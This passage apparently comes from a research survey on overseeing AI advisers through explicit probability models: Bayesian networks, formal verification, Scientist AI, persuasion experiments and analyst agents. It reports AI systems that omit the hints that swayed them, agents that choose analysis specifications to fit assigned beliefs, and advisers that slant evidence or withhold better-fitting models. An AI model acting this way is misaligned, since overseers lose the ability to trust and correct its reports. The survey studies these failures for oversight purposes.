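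ANCHOR also gives an answer more often than BIRD. In its original form, BIRD matched only 88 percent of the situations to a factor on its list and returned "unknown" for the rest, whereas ANCHOR matched almost all of them. An "unknown" is useful information for an overseer, and Qiu and colleagues warn that matching more situations can replace an honest abstention with a confident mistake. They also warn that the AI system may invent structure that isn't there.

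### When the AI's own judgment does better

Other experiments found that explicit calculation made forecasts worse. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecaster that keeps a running list of the evidence for and against an outcome. After each search, the AI system revises its probability using its own judgment. Murphy then used Bayes' rule to recalculate the probabilities for 80 questions from the same evidence, based on an AI system's ratings of how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no.

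The AI system's own updates had a Brier score of about 0.088. The best version of the explicit calculation scored about 0.117, only modestly better than the 0.136 from ignoring the search results. That version gave each result about a third of its full weight to allow for overlapping evidence, and Murphy chose this fraction because it worked best on those same questions.

The more accurate method leaves less for an overseer to check. In one run, an AI system estimated the probability that a map website would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Its estimate stayed at 65 percent for several steps, then dropped to 28 percent when it submitted its answer. It had found no new evidence but had begun to give weight to the site's use of old static maps. The drop was in the right direction, since the site didn't adopt the name in time, but no calculation shows why the estimate should have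 fallen by 37 points rather than 10.

Older AI systems forecast worse when simply told to use Bayesian reasoning. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four AI systems from 2024, including GPT-4o, using 100 questions. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.03, one of only two significant effects. It also made forecasts more extreme, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. Prompts to consider base rates appeared to help slightly, but this could have been chance.

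Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. AuditForecast usually adjusts a calculated base probability with a few modest multipliers. Murphy's explicit version started from a market price or 50 percent and had to turn long passages of search results into likelihood ratios. This explanation is only plausible, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Even so, an institution that requires a probability model for every recommendation should expect the requirement to reduce accuracy on some kinds of question.

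### Programs that the reader can change

Squiggle AI gives its user the most control. The research organisation QURI built it to turn a question into an estimation program, typically 100 to 200 lines long, which the user can edit and run again. A user who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and see how the answer changes. For example, in its estimate of whether a small charity should pay for the messaging service Slack, the user could change the assumption that each Slack user would save one to four hours a month.

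QURI has no quantitative measure of how good the programs are. The roughly 20 people who attended its workshops strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand. QURI also reports that the programs are often highly overconfident, leave out important considerations and give very different answers from one run to the next. It recommends generating several programs for each question. One program valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range QURI calls clearly overconfident. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer AI systems have long since surpassed. Long programs will probably remain hard to explain to someone who doesn't code.

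QURI also noticed that Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but immediately estimated the impact of each and ranked them when asked. Asking for a calculation can therefore produce a recommendation that the AI system would otherwise have hesitated to give. In a separate essay, QURI suggests that making such quantitative models easy to audit could help people oversee AI systems with goals of their own, but expects it to be hard to evaluate how easy a model is to audit.

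None of these projects tested whether people can find errors in the calculations. The closest experiments showed people the "weight of evidence" (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) for each possible answer. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw these weights relied less on the AI and made better decisions than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation, though some still relied on wrong or misleading evidence. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), weight-of-evidence explanations helped people predict more accurately where ships were heading, but in another task underreliance fell while overreliance rose.

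## Bayesian networks between the AI and the decision

One proposed remedy for detachment is to have a Bayesian network do the calculation, so that the AI system can't choose multipliers to fit an answer it has already picked. An institution builds the network in advance, and the AI system reads the case and fills in the facts. How much this would help depends partly on how often AI systems leave out what influenced them when they explain their reasoning. The closest evidence comes from experiments on written reasoning, not on probability models.

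### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers often test AI systems by adding a hint towards a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then checking whether the system's reasoning mentions the hint. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials, nearly all of this kind, on 11 leading AI systems. Some hints looked like a software tag marking an answer as verified, and others were statements that a usually correct user believed the answer. When given ordinary instructions to think step by step, the systems mentioned the hint in only 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When asked afterwards, they said in 99.4 percent of cases that they had noticed the hint, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

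The 20.7 percent figure is easy to misread because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect, and an explanation can be faithful without mentioning such a hint. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and didn't mention a tag that pointed to "General Development Plan". In the main experiment, the AI systems chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and didn't mention the hint in 382 of those cases, or 30 percent. The share would be higher in ordinary use, because in a third of the trials the AI systems were told to report hints, and they always did.

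That instruction had drawbacks. When Mehta gave it with questions that contained no hints, the AI systems still reported a hint 68 percent of the time. In another experiment, accuracy was 28 percent with the instruction and 44 percent without it, and the AI systems followed misleading hints more often with it, although the two groups of questions weren't matched. An overseer who orders an AI adviser to disclose every influence may therefore get a list that includes influences that didn't exist.

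Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked only at cases where an AI system gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The 10,506 cases came from 12 AI systems that write out private reasoning before a visible answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the private reasoning in 55 percent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32 percent, and in neither in 12 percent. The share with these words only in the private reasoning ranged from 20 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. It was higher for hints that involved leaked or unauthorized information than for hints that cited a professor's opinion.

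These figures are approximate. The method searched for keywords such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for other reasons, and an AI system may sometimes have chosen the wrong answer without relying on the hint. The figures still give anyone who relies on an AI adviser's probability model a reason for caution, because that model is part of the visible answer.

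*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used AI judges to assess, in largely the same cases, whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 40 percent for one AI system to 90 percent for another. A 2025 study had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Because the rates vary so widely, an institution would have to test the particular AI system it uses.

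### Which sentence mattered?

Even when an AI's written reasoning includes the sentence that influenced a later step, readers may not recognize it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with reasoning that two AI systems had written about school maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the AI system rewrite a later one. If the later sentence changed its meaning, it had depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick which of four candidates the later sentence depended on. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

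One problem concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the AI system began to work out something else. A reader might expect the later sentence to depend on an earlier one that gave the distance, but the system didn't need that one, presumably because the problem also stated the distance.

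This is a harder test than an overseer needs to pass. Participants had to identify what led the AI system to write a particular sentence, not judge whether the argument supports its conclusion, so one could have understood the maths perfectly and still scored 29 percent. But the result does count against reading the text as a record of how the AI system reached its answer. When a calculation actually produces the answer, anyone can find out which parts matter by changing a number and running it again.

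### A benefit claim in three layers

Leonelli calls his design the Glassbox Framework and illustrates it with an application for a state benefit. The work is divided among three layers.

In the governance layer, legal authorities and other experts specify the Bayesian network's variables, the arrows between them and the starting probabilities before any applications arrive. In the example, employment status, income, residency and contribution record each have an arrow to eligibility. Another arrow runs from employment status to income, because people without a job are less likely to have a regular income. This layer also includes the rules for who may change the network and how the institution informs the people affected.

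In the inference layer, an AI system reads the applicant's file and proposes a value for each variable. The network checks whether the values fit together. In the example, the AI system is confident that the applicant is unemployed but also finds a weak sign of regular income. The network flags the conflict and sends the AI system back to look specifically at bank statements and other evidence of income. On the second reading, the AI system finds no regular income, and the network calculates the result:

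| Variable | What the AI system found | Probability after the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed | 91% |
| Residency | Confirmed resident | 97% |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | 88% |
| Income | Unclear at first, then none received | 83% |
| Eligibility | Calculated by the network | 87% |

In the accountability layer, the applicant, an auditor or an appeal body can examine this record. The institution can also review many records together to see whether the same conflict keeps arising with the network.

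An auditor would question the 87 percent chance of eligibility in the last row. If applicants must meet all four conditions, their chance of being eligible can't be higher than 83 percent, the chance that they meet the least certain condition. Depending on how the conditions are related, it could be as low as 59 percent. The 87 percent could still be right if, for example, the law allows some income. The record makes this apparent discrepancy easy to spot, but resolving it would require the probability tables, which Leonelli doesn't give for this invented case.

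### Treating the AI's reading as evidence

Leonelli argues that the network should treat the AI system's reading as evidence with a likelihood ratio, like the warning in the pump example, rather than as fact. Suppose 10 percent of unemployed applicants have a regular income, and the AI system is four times as likely to report one when it exists as when it doesn't. If the system reports a regular income, the odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31 percent, compared with 100 percent if the network treated the report as fact.

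The network's use of statistics about other applicants protects an applicant whose one-off payment the AI system has mistaken for a salary. But if an applicant really does collect rent every month, the network gives too little weight to the AI system's correct reading. The statistics can therefore outweigh the facts of an unusual case, which is awkward when the law makes eligibility depend on the applicant's own circumstances.

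The method also needs a trustworthy likelihood ratio. An AI system's internal scores measure how likely each word is to come next, and nobody has a general way to convert them into the ratios the network requires. An institution could instead estimate the ratio from files that people have already checked, but it would have to repeat this whenever it changed the AI system or started receiving a different kind of document.

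### What applicants could contest

An applicant could use the record to challenge a specific step. Someone with 24 months of contributions could point to the row that lists 18 and send in the missing payslips. An auditor could compare the conditions with the statute, and a lawyer could question whether the law supports the arrow from employment to income. After a successful challenge, the institution could correct the network and rerun it to see whether the decision changes. An explanation written after the decision doesn't allow this, because correcting the explanation wouldn't affect the decision.

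The applicant would need to see the record itself, because in the Glassbox design an AI system also turns the network's result back into ordinary language, and the letter it writes could misdescribe the calculation.

Detachment could also return in the inputs. The network's calculation produces the result, but the AI system chooses its inputs. Suppose the file contains a note that a previous caseworker suspected fraud. The note might lead the AI system to read ambiguous evidence less favourably, and the hint experiments suggest that it might not mention this. An AI system could also slant its reading deliberately to get the claim rejected. In either case, the record would show a low probability for one condition, but not why the AI system read the evidence that way.

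The network's consistency check catches only some of these errors. If the AI system reads 8 months of contributions as 18, and that figure fits everything else, the check won't trigger a second reading. The check may even introduce errors, because it triggers another reading only when the first is surprising. In the benefit example, the second reading matched the network's prediction, but it could still have been wrong. A caseworker who compared a random sample of files with the original documents would have some chance of catching both the errors the check missed and those it introduced.

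### Who draws the network, and who may change it

Leonelli considers translating language into variables the hardest technical problem in the design. Unemployment can appear in a document as a plain statement, a description of someone's week or an inference from their bank account. The same phrase can refer to different variables in different documents, and some legally important ideas don't fit a short list of values. If the AI system consistently misses the language that signals a condition, the estimates can even be reversed, so that the condition appears more probable when it is absent. Inspecting the network's structure would not reveal this error.

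The choice of variables matters just as much. A network learned from past decisions would reflect how officials used to decide, including any wrongful refusals. Experts could write the network from the statute instead, but this is slow, and they may disagree about what the law means. They may also leave out an arrow, as many of the BARD teams apparently did. Having the AI system build the network, as in ANCHOR, takes less work, but Qiu and colleagues caution that the system's biases can carry over into the network.

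A network also needs revising when the law changes or new kinds of evidence appear. Leonelli treats every change to its structure as a policy decision that needs authorization, rather than a software update. He leaves open who should have that authority, how they should settle disagreements, and how a judge or a patient could audit a network that someone else built. Each new area of decision-making needs its own network, so these questions would recur.

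Leonelli also shares one of the sceptics' worries. If the experts get the network wrong, it will produce orderly records of wrong decisions, and these "may command more institutional authority than a bare LLM output". Glassbox is a design, and he says he has not built it. No user trial has tested whether applicants would find the mistakes in such a record or be intimidated by it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof about a world model

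A benefit office can list its conditions because a statute defines them, but most decisions have no such list. Two broader proposals would rely on a world model, which describes how actions lead to consequences.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach with three parts: a mathematical world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit, provided the world model is right.

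An overseer would receive the world model, the specification and a certificate that ordinary software could check. For a pump, the certificate might prove that an AI controller keeps the annual risk of a burst pipe below 1 in 100,000. As with the path through the maze, the overseer wouldn't need to know how the AI found its control strategy, so detachment would matter much less.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the world model. If the model counts one sensor as two independent ones, every step of the proof may be valid and the certified probability of the burst pipe still too low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct". Part of the difficulty appears in its discussion of turning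 learned skills into verified code, which notes that a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognize their mother. Much of what an AI adviser learns may be similarly hard to write down.

Supporters can reply that the method doesn't have to cover everything at once. Engineers already have precise descriptions of software and computer chips, so a proof about the description is better evidence about the real thing. The UK research agency ARIA has moved its programme in this direction. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could have real economic impact in safety-critical settings. In late 2025 the agency shifted effort from the programme's machine-learning strand to its mathematical tools. ARIA (2025) explained the shift by saying that AI might change society sooner than expected and that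 information technology gives faster feedback. It also cited a US defence programme that had shown a decade earlier that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure.

In a 2026 update, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications and said the tools still had to mature into open, usable infrastructure. Proving that code can't crash in a certain way would be valuable, but certifying advice about a hospital or an economy would require much more.

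### Scientist AI: a predictor without a stake

The other proposal, Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made in 2025, would have an AI system learn the world model instead of having people write it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument for Scientist AI's central component, a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

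Most of the text the predictor learns from would be labelled as something somebody said, to stop it from just imitating what people say. A web page claiming that a pump is safe would become "this author wrote that the pump is safe", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the pump is safe. Its training would also never reward it for what happens after people act on its predictions, so that it has no incentive to skew an answer to bring about a particular outcome.

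To answer a hard question, a second component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements, which for the pump might include "the bearing is worn" and "the vibration sensor is faulty". The predictor would assign them probabilities, and the final answer would average over them. An overseer could see the statements along with the answer. But the predictor can also give a probability directly, without intermediate statements, so an institution that wanted an explanation would have to require the slower method.

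The same predictor could act as a guardrail for another AI by comparing the odds of harm if that AI acts with the odds if it doesn't. If harm is 4 percent likely when the AI acts and 1 percent likely when it doesn't, the ratio of the odds is about 4. The guardrail would block the action if the logarithm of this ratio exceeded a set limit.

One objection is that the predictor could be detached from its own explanations and give answers that don't reflect what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that the intermediate statements feed directly into the prediction, and that training penalizes a set of statements whose probabilities don't support the conclusion. Training should therefore discourage plausible stories invented afterwards. They concede that this reply is incomplete, because the predictor may hold information that it can't express as statements. It is also a theoretical argument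 about how training should work, and the hint experiments are a reason to want evidence from a trained system.

Another worry is that training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, one that repeatedly understates the risk of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000. The researchers argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem is reassuring only to the extent that these two arguments are sound.

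It also leaves out several dangers relevant to oversight. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power, and people can misuse accurate predictions. The data may not contain enough information to recognize a new hazard. The paper states what a text-labelling system must achieve but doesn't provide one.

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still in development at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. A guardrail can block a harmful action without showing anyone its reasoning, so a successful demonstration may not show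 whether people can find errors in Scientist AI's explanations.

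## Advisers who choose the model: the investment experiments

An institution that builds its own Bayesian network decides how evidence will count before any of it arrives, whereas an adviser who writes a probability model on the spot has usually seen the evidence first. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory about what can happen when that adviser also has a stake in the answer. Both sides see the same data, and the adviser neither hides nor invents any of it. AI systems can also persuade people by supplying many factual claims, but here the adviser supplies only a way of interpreting the shared data.

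Such a reading, or account, is a small probability model that states how probable the observed data would be if various things were true. The receiver adopts the adviser's account if its fit is at least as good as that of their own, meaning that it makes the data at least as probable:

probability of the data under the adviser's account ≥ probability of the data under the receiver's own account

The weakness of this test is that the adviser picked the account after seeing the data, though the test looks sensible and statisticians often choose between hypotheses in much the same way.

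### A false account that fits better

Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory with a simple investment task in *Narrative Persuasion*. This example follows one of their illustrations. A company succeeded in one of years 1 to 3, all of years 4 to 6, and two of years 7 to 10. It changed its chief executive once, and each chief executive has a fixed chance of success every year. An investor who doesn't know when the change happened wants to know the chance of success next year.

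| | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executive | After year 6 | After year 3 |
| Success rate before | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Success rate after | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| Probability of the ten-year record | (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² × (1/2)⁴ = 0.00137 | (1/3) × (2/3)² × (5/7)⁵ × (2/7)² = 0.00225 |
| Chance of success next year | 50% | 71% |

The record is 1.6 times as probable under the false account as under the true one. The false account also predicts more success, because it attributes three of the old chief executive's good years to the new one. Checking it against the record would only reassure the investor, who would find exactly one success in the three years before the supposed change and five in the seven years after it.

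An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can claim a higher success rate, up to a point. If the account keeps the change after year 3 but claims an 85 percent success rate since then, the record has a probability of 0.00148, still higher than under the true account. At 95 percent, the probability falls to 0.00029, about a fifth of what it is under the true account. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement, since the accounts that fit the record best tend to move beliefs least.

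The trade-off follows from Bayes' rule, which limits how well an account can fit if it is to raise a probability from one level (the prior) to another (the posterior):

fit ≤ prior / posterior

For example, suppose someone claims that a single successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James, the basketball star. If the prior is one in a million, an account that raises it to 50 percent must assign the free throw a probability of at most 2 in a million. Players make free throws all the time, so any ordinary account fits the evidence far better.

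Noisy data give the persuader much more freedom to choose a model. In the working paper that preceded the published theory, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) describe an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose the investor assumes that the chance of success was the same throughout and initially considers every value equally likely. The record then has a probability of 1/60, or 1.7 percent, and the next start-up has a 57 percent chance of success. A persuader replies that the entrepreneur's chances changed after the second failure. This raises the probability of the record to 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3 percent, and the next start-up's chance of success to 80 percent. A longer record wouldn't necessarily protect the investor, because the persuader would have more points at which to claim the chances changed.

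The theory assumes that receivers can judge accounts but don't come up with new ones, and that they don't adjust for the adviser's freedom to choose an account after seeing the data.

Comparing how well models fit the evidence can expose an error if someone proposes the right alternative. In the pump example, the model that counted one sensor twice assigned a probability of 6.4 percent to seeing both the warning and the wear report. If every wear report comes with a warning, because both use the same readings, the corrected model assigns 16 percent. An overseer who compared the two models would choose the corrected one, but an AI adviser seeking a shutdown would have no reason to mention it.

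A receiver can also combine the competing models instead of choosing one. Suppose the company's investor initially considers both dates for the new chief executive equally likely, and all possible success rates equally likely too. Bayes' rule then gives the false date 61 percent of the weight and the true date 39 percent. The combined forecast is 60 percent, which is still too high but much closer to the truth than the adviser's 71 percent.

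### Experiments with paid advisers

Barron and Fries showed pairs of participants ten years of results from a fictional company. The adviser sent the investor an account consisting of three numbers: the date the company's success rate changed, the rate before the change, and the rate after it. The investor then estimated the current success rate, and a more accurate estimate gave a better chance of a bonus. A third of the advisers also gained from an accurate estimate, a third from an optimistic one, and a third from a pessimistic one. Investors knew that all three kinds of adviser existed but not which kind they had.

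In one experiment, with 360 participants, the advisers knew the true account. In another, also with 360, they knew no more than the investors, and the investors knew this. In both experiments, advisers shifted investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers. The second result is more surprising, because those investors could have ignored the message without losing any information.

The advisers' accounts followed the pattern of the false account above. Advisers who gained from optimism claimed a higher success rate under the new chief executive and a lower one under the old, while those who gained from pessimism did the reverse. The old success rate had no direct effect on anyone's pay, so advisers were apparently adjusting it to make the whole account fit.

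To test whether fit itself persuades, the researchers added a computer adviser that always gave the correct current success rate. It supported this figure with the best-fitting date and earlier success rate in some rounds, and with randomly chosen ones in others. Investors chose between its account and a human adviser's without knowing which was which. They chose the human's account 7.8 percentage points less often when the computer used the best-fitting numbers than when it used random ones. Even so, the researchers' estimates imply that investors would choose an account with the best possible fit over one with the worst only about 80 percent of the time.

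In the opening round, the computer's account was the complete truth, yet investors chose the human adviser's account 49 percent of the time, about what they would have done by guessing. This suggests that investors could hardly tell the true process from one that a person had made up to fit the data. The 49 percent isn't a rate of successful deception, because some of the human accounts came from advisers who gained from accuracy.

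Another experiment tested whether giving reasons makes a claim more persuasive. Some investors saw the adviser's whole account, while others saw only the claimed current success rate. On average, the explanation made no difference to how closely investors followed the claim. But the researchers estimated that the worst-fitting explanations left investors about 3 percentage points further from the claim than no explanation would have, while the best-fitting ones brought them just under 1 point closer. An explanation had to fit better than roughly 80 percent of the possible ones to be more persuasive than the claim alone.

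Requiring advisers to show their working may therefore hold back one who explains badly. It is less likely to do so with an AI adviser, which could score all 707 possible combinations of date and earlier success rate almost instantly and send the best.

### Three protections and a rival account

Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors from advisers who knew the truth and had a reason to mislead. Without protection, investors' estimates were off by 15.3 percentage points on average.

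| Protection | Change in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Investors learned how their adviser was paid | −0.7 |
| Investors wrote down their own account first | +0.5 |
| Advisers couldn't see the company's record | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of two points or so.

Telling investors about the adviser's incentives made them more sceptical and greatly reduced the influence of advisers who wanted them to be optimistic or pessimistic. But about 30 percent of the accounts from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and investors became suspicious of those as well. Their error fell by about 1.6 points when the adviser had lied and rose by 2.4 points when the adviser had told the truth. Both estimates are imprecise, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

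Making an estimate first seemed to help in the apartment experiments, so the result for investors who wrote down their own account first is discouraging. But participants in the apartment experiments could spot an obvious oddity, such as too many bathrooms, before the formula distracted them. Ten years of successes and failures contain nothing so obvious, and an investor's first attempt may fit that record worse than the adviser's account does.

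Hiding the record from advisers should have stopped them from tailoring their accounts to it. But they still knew the true success rates, so they could guess roughly what the record looked like. Ten years of noisy data may also be too little to expose a lie, even one told by an adviser who hadn't seen the record.

A rival account worked better. In the experiment with the computer adviser, human advisers saw its account before writing their own. When the computer's account fitted well, theirs fitted better too, and those with a motive to mislead made less biased claims. The reduction was about 5 percentage points as the rival's fit went from the worst possible to the best. (A note to these results defines bias as distance from the figure the adviser wanted investors to believe, which would reverse the finding, but the text and the prediction under test both treat it as a reduction.)

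This rival was unusually helpful because it always gave the correct current success rate. Debate between AI systems also relies on rival accounts, but both sides may be trying to win. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts that competing persuaders will move towards accounts that fit the data too closely. These accounts make the data unsurprising, so the receiver learns little. An honest persuader may do better with a false account that leads to the right belief, because a rival could offer an account that fits the data better than the true one.

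Exposing a false account may not undo its effects. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran online experiments on how information affects people's beliefs after they learn it is false. False stories still had a substantial effect, while false numbers had little or none. Barron and Fries found a related effect in which investors gave more weight to the years after the date when the adviser said a change had occurred. An account could therefore influence how investors read the record even if they rejected its conclusion.

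*Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) is a registered plan for a further experiment to test a stronger protection, an explicit warning to some investors that their adviser has a conflict of interest, with no additional information. The planned sample is 720 participants, and the registry entry lists no results. The entry puts persuasion in the earlier experiment with equally informed advisers at 4.8 percentage points, a modest effect. Barron's website lists the main paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review* in 2026.

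### Accounts prepared in advance

*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that requiring advisers to commit to an account before the data arrive may not prevent tailoring if they can offer several. In the paper's example, a politician tells a voter before an election that the voting system is fair, but also spreads a theory that the election is rigged. A win fits the first account, while a voter who expected a win finds that rigging better explains a loss. Either result makes the voter more confident that the politician is the legitimate winner.

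Her theory also limits how far this can go. Suppose a mechanic will inspect the pump, and an AI adviser wants the overseer to expect a failure whatever the mechanic finds. It prepares one account for a good result and another for a bad one. The overseer will adopt the first after a good result only if it makes that result at least as probable as the second does, and the reverse must hold after a bad result. The fits of the two accounts, each for its own result, must therefore add up to at least 1. Since neither can exceed the prior divided by the posterior:

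prior/posterior + prior/posterior ≥ 1

The posterior can therefore be at most twice the prior. With the pump's prior of 20 percent, the adviser could raise the overseer's estimate to 40 percent whatever the mechanic found, but not to the 60 percent needed for a shutdown. With a prior of 30 percent it could reach that threshold, and with a prior of 50 percent the maximum is 100 percent, so the adviser is not constrained.

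The BARD experiments suggested asking an AI adviser for two or three alternative structures. Aina's result is a reason to have the adviser also assign a probability to each alternative before the evidence arrives. If the overseer then applies Bayes' rule to all the alternatives together, their estimate can't rise under every possible outcome. Getting the alternatives from somebody else would also help.

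### AI analysts with a conclusion in mind

Barron and Fries's advisers chose only three numbers. An AI system analysing a real dataset must choose a specification, which includes what to measure, which cases to include, which other factors to adjust for, and what statistical method to use. Several defensible specifications may give different answers.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. They used four questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating its belief and instructions to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. The 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

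Agents with opposite beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between their estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. The researchers then scrambled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank but did not disappear, so at least part of it must have come from the agents' choices rather than the data.

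The agents' logs show how this happened. Results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. For example, two agents found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration beliefs accepted the result, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them. Either response would be reasonable alone, but agents that question results only when they contradict their assigned beliefs will tend to reach conclusions that fit those beliefs. The agents also tended to choose a final specification that supported their assigned belief more than the average one they had tried.

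Reviewers could not easily have caught this, because the problem was mostly in the specifications that the agents had tried and not reported. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and pass rates were similar for agents with opposite beliefs. Expert human reviewers examined 40 reports and passed 31 by a majority. They often disagreed, so a pass doesn't guarantee a sound analysis.

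In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested more explicit pressure. They ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets and specified in advance what quantity to estimate. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the AI system to look for supporting results. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation than under the most sceptical one. Results still shifted with the prompt among the runs that passed an audit.

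That audit used the full record of each run, including code and intermediate results. It rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest prompt and 21 percent of those with the sceptical one. Full records may therefore help catch an AI system that openly searches for a particular result. They may be less useful against the agents in the study by Miao and colleagues, whose individual steps mostly looked reasonable.

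Stated beliefs were enough to produce clear gaps in Miao's study, but describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. This may be because Miao's agents had to work through ten rounds of specifications, so small preferences could add up.

An AI system can also reach the desired verdict without changing its estimates much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents were told to select the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent's usual verdict changed to support for the hypothesis. In 12 of its 20 runs, its plan did not say what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. With ordinary instructions, 9 of 20 plans omitted this criterion, and only 2 of those 9 runs supported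 the hypothesis. Another agent more often adopted a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures showed an effect. An overseer can prevent this by setting the decision rule beforehand, as with the pump's 60 percent threshold.

AI agents also make it cheap to find out what other analyses would have shown. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data:

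m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

Collecting 4,392 specifications that passed review for the immigration question cost about $100. One human team had reported a strong negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 66 of the 4,392 gave a result at least that negative. Of the statistically significant human analyses, 40 percent were in the most extreme 5 percent of the distribution.

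An overseer could use the same method to see whether an AI adviser's figure is typical. A typical figure isn't necessarily right, because all the analyses may share a mistake and the best one may be unusual. The distribution of results also depends on which AI agents run the analyses and what beliefs they are given, so the AI adviser shouldn't choose them.

### Testing an account on fresh data

If an adviser has already seen the data, a good fit is weak evidence for a probability model, because the adviser can build a false model to fit. A stronger test uses data that the adviser hasn't seen. Barron and Fries give the example of a firm that shares only part of its data with a consultancy and keeps the rest to check the consultancy's suggestions.

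How well this works depends on how much data the overseer holds back. In the company example, the true success rate is 1/2 and the false account puts it at 5/7. Each new failure multiplies the odds in favour of the true account by 1.75, and each new success multiplies them by 0.7. With equal numbers of each, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.1 a year, so starting from even odds, it would take about 30 years to reach 20 to 1. An AI adviser that forecasts the failure of hundreds of pumps could face an equally demanding test within months, but one that advises on a merger or a war may never face one.

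The overseer also can't keep reusing the same held-back data. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an analyst who repeatedly consults a dataset can end up fitting its quirks, even if every step looks sound. An AI adviser that learns how each attempt scored could do the same.

Even unlimited fresh data may not help if the adviser chooses which factors to discuss. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) analyse a receiver who sees the exact relationships among the factors the adviser mentions. This receiver accepts a causal claim only if those relationships rule out every other explanation that uses the same factors.

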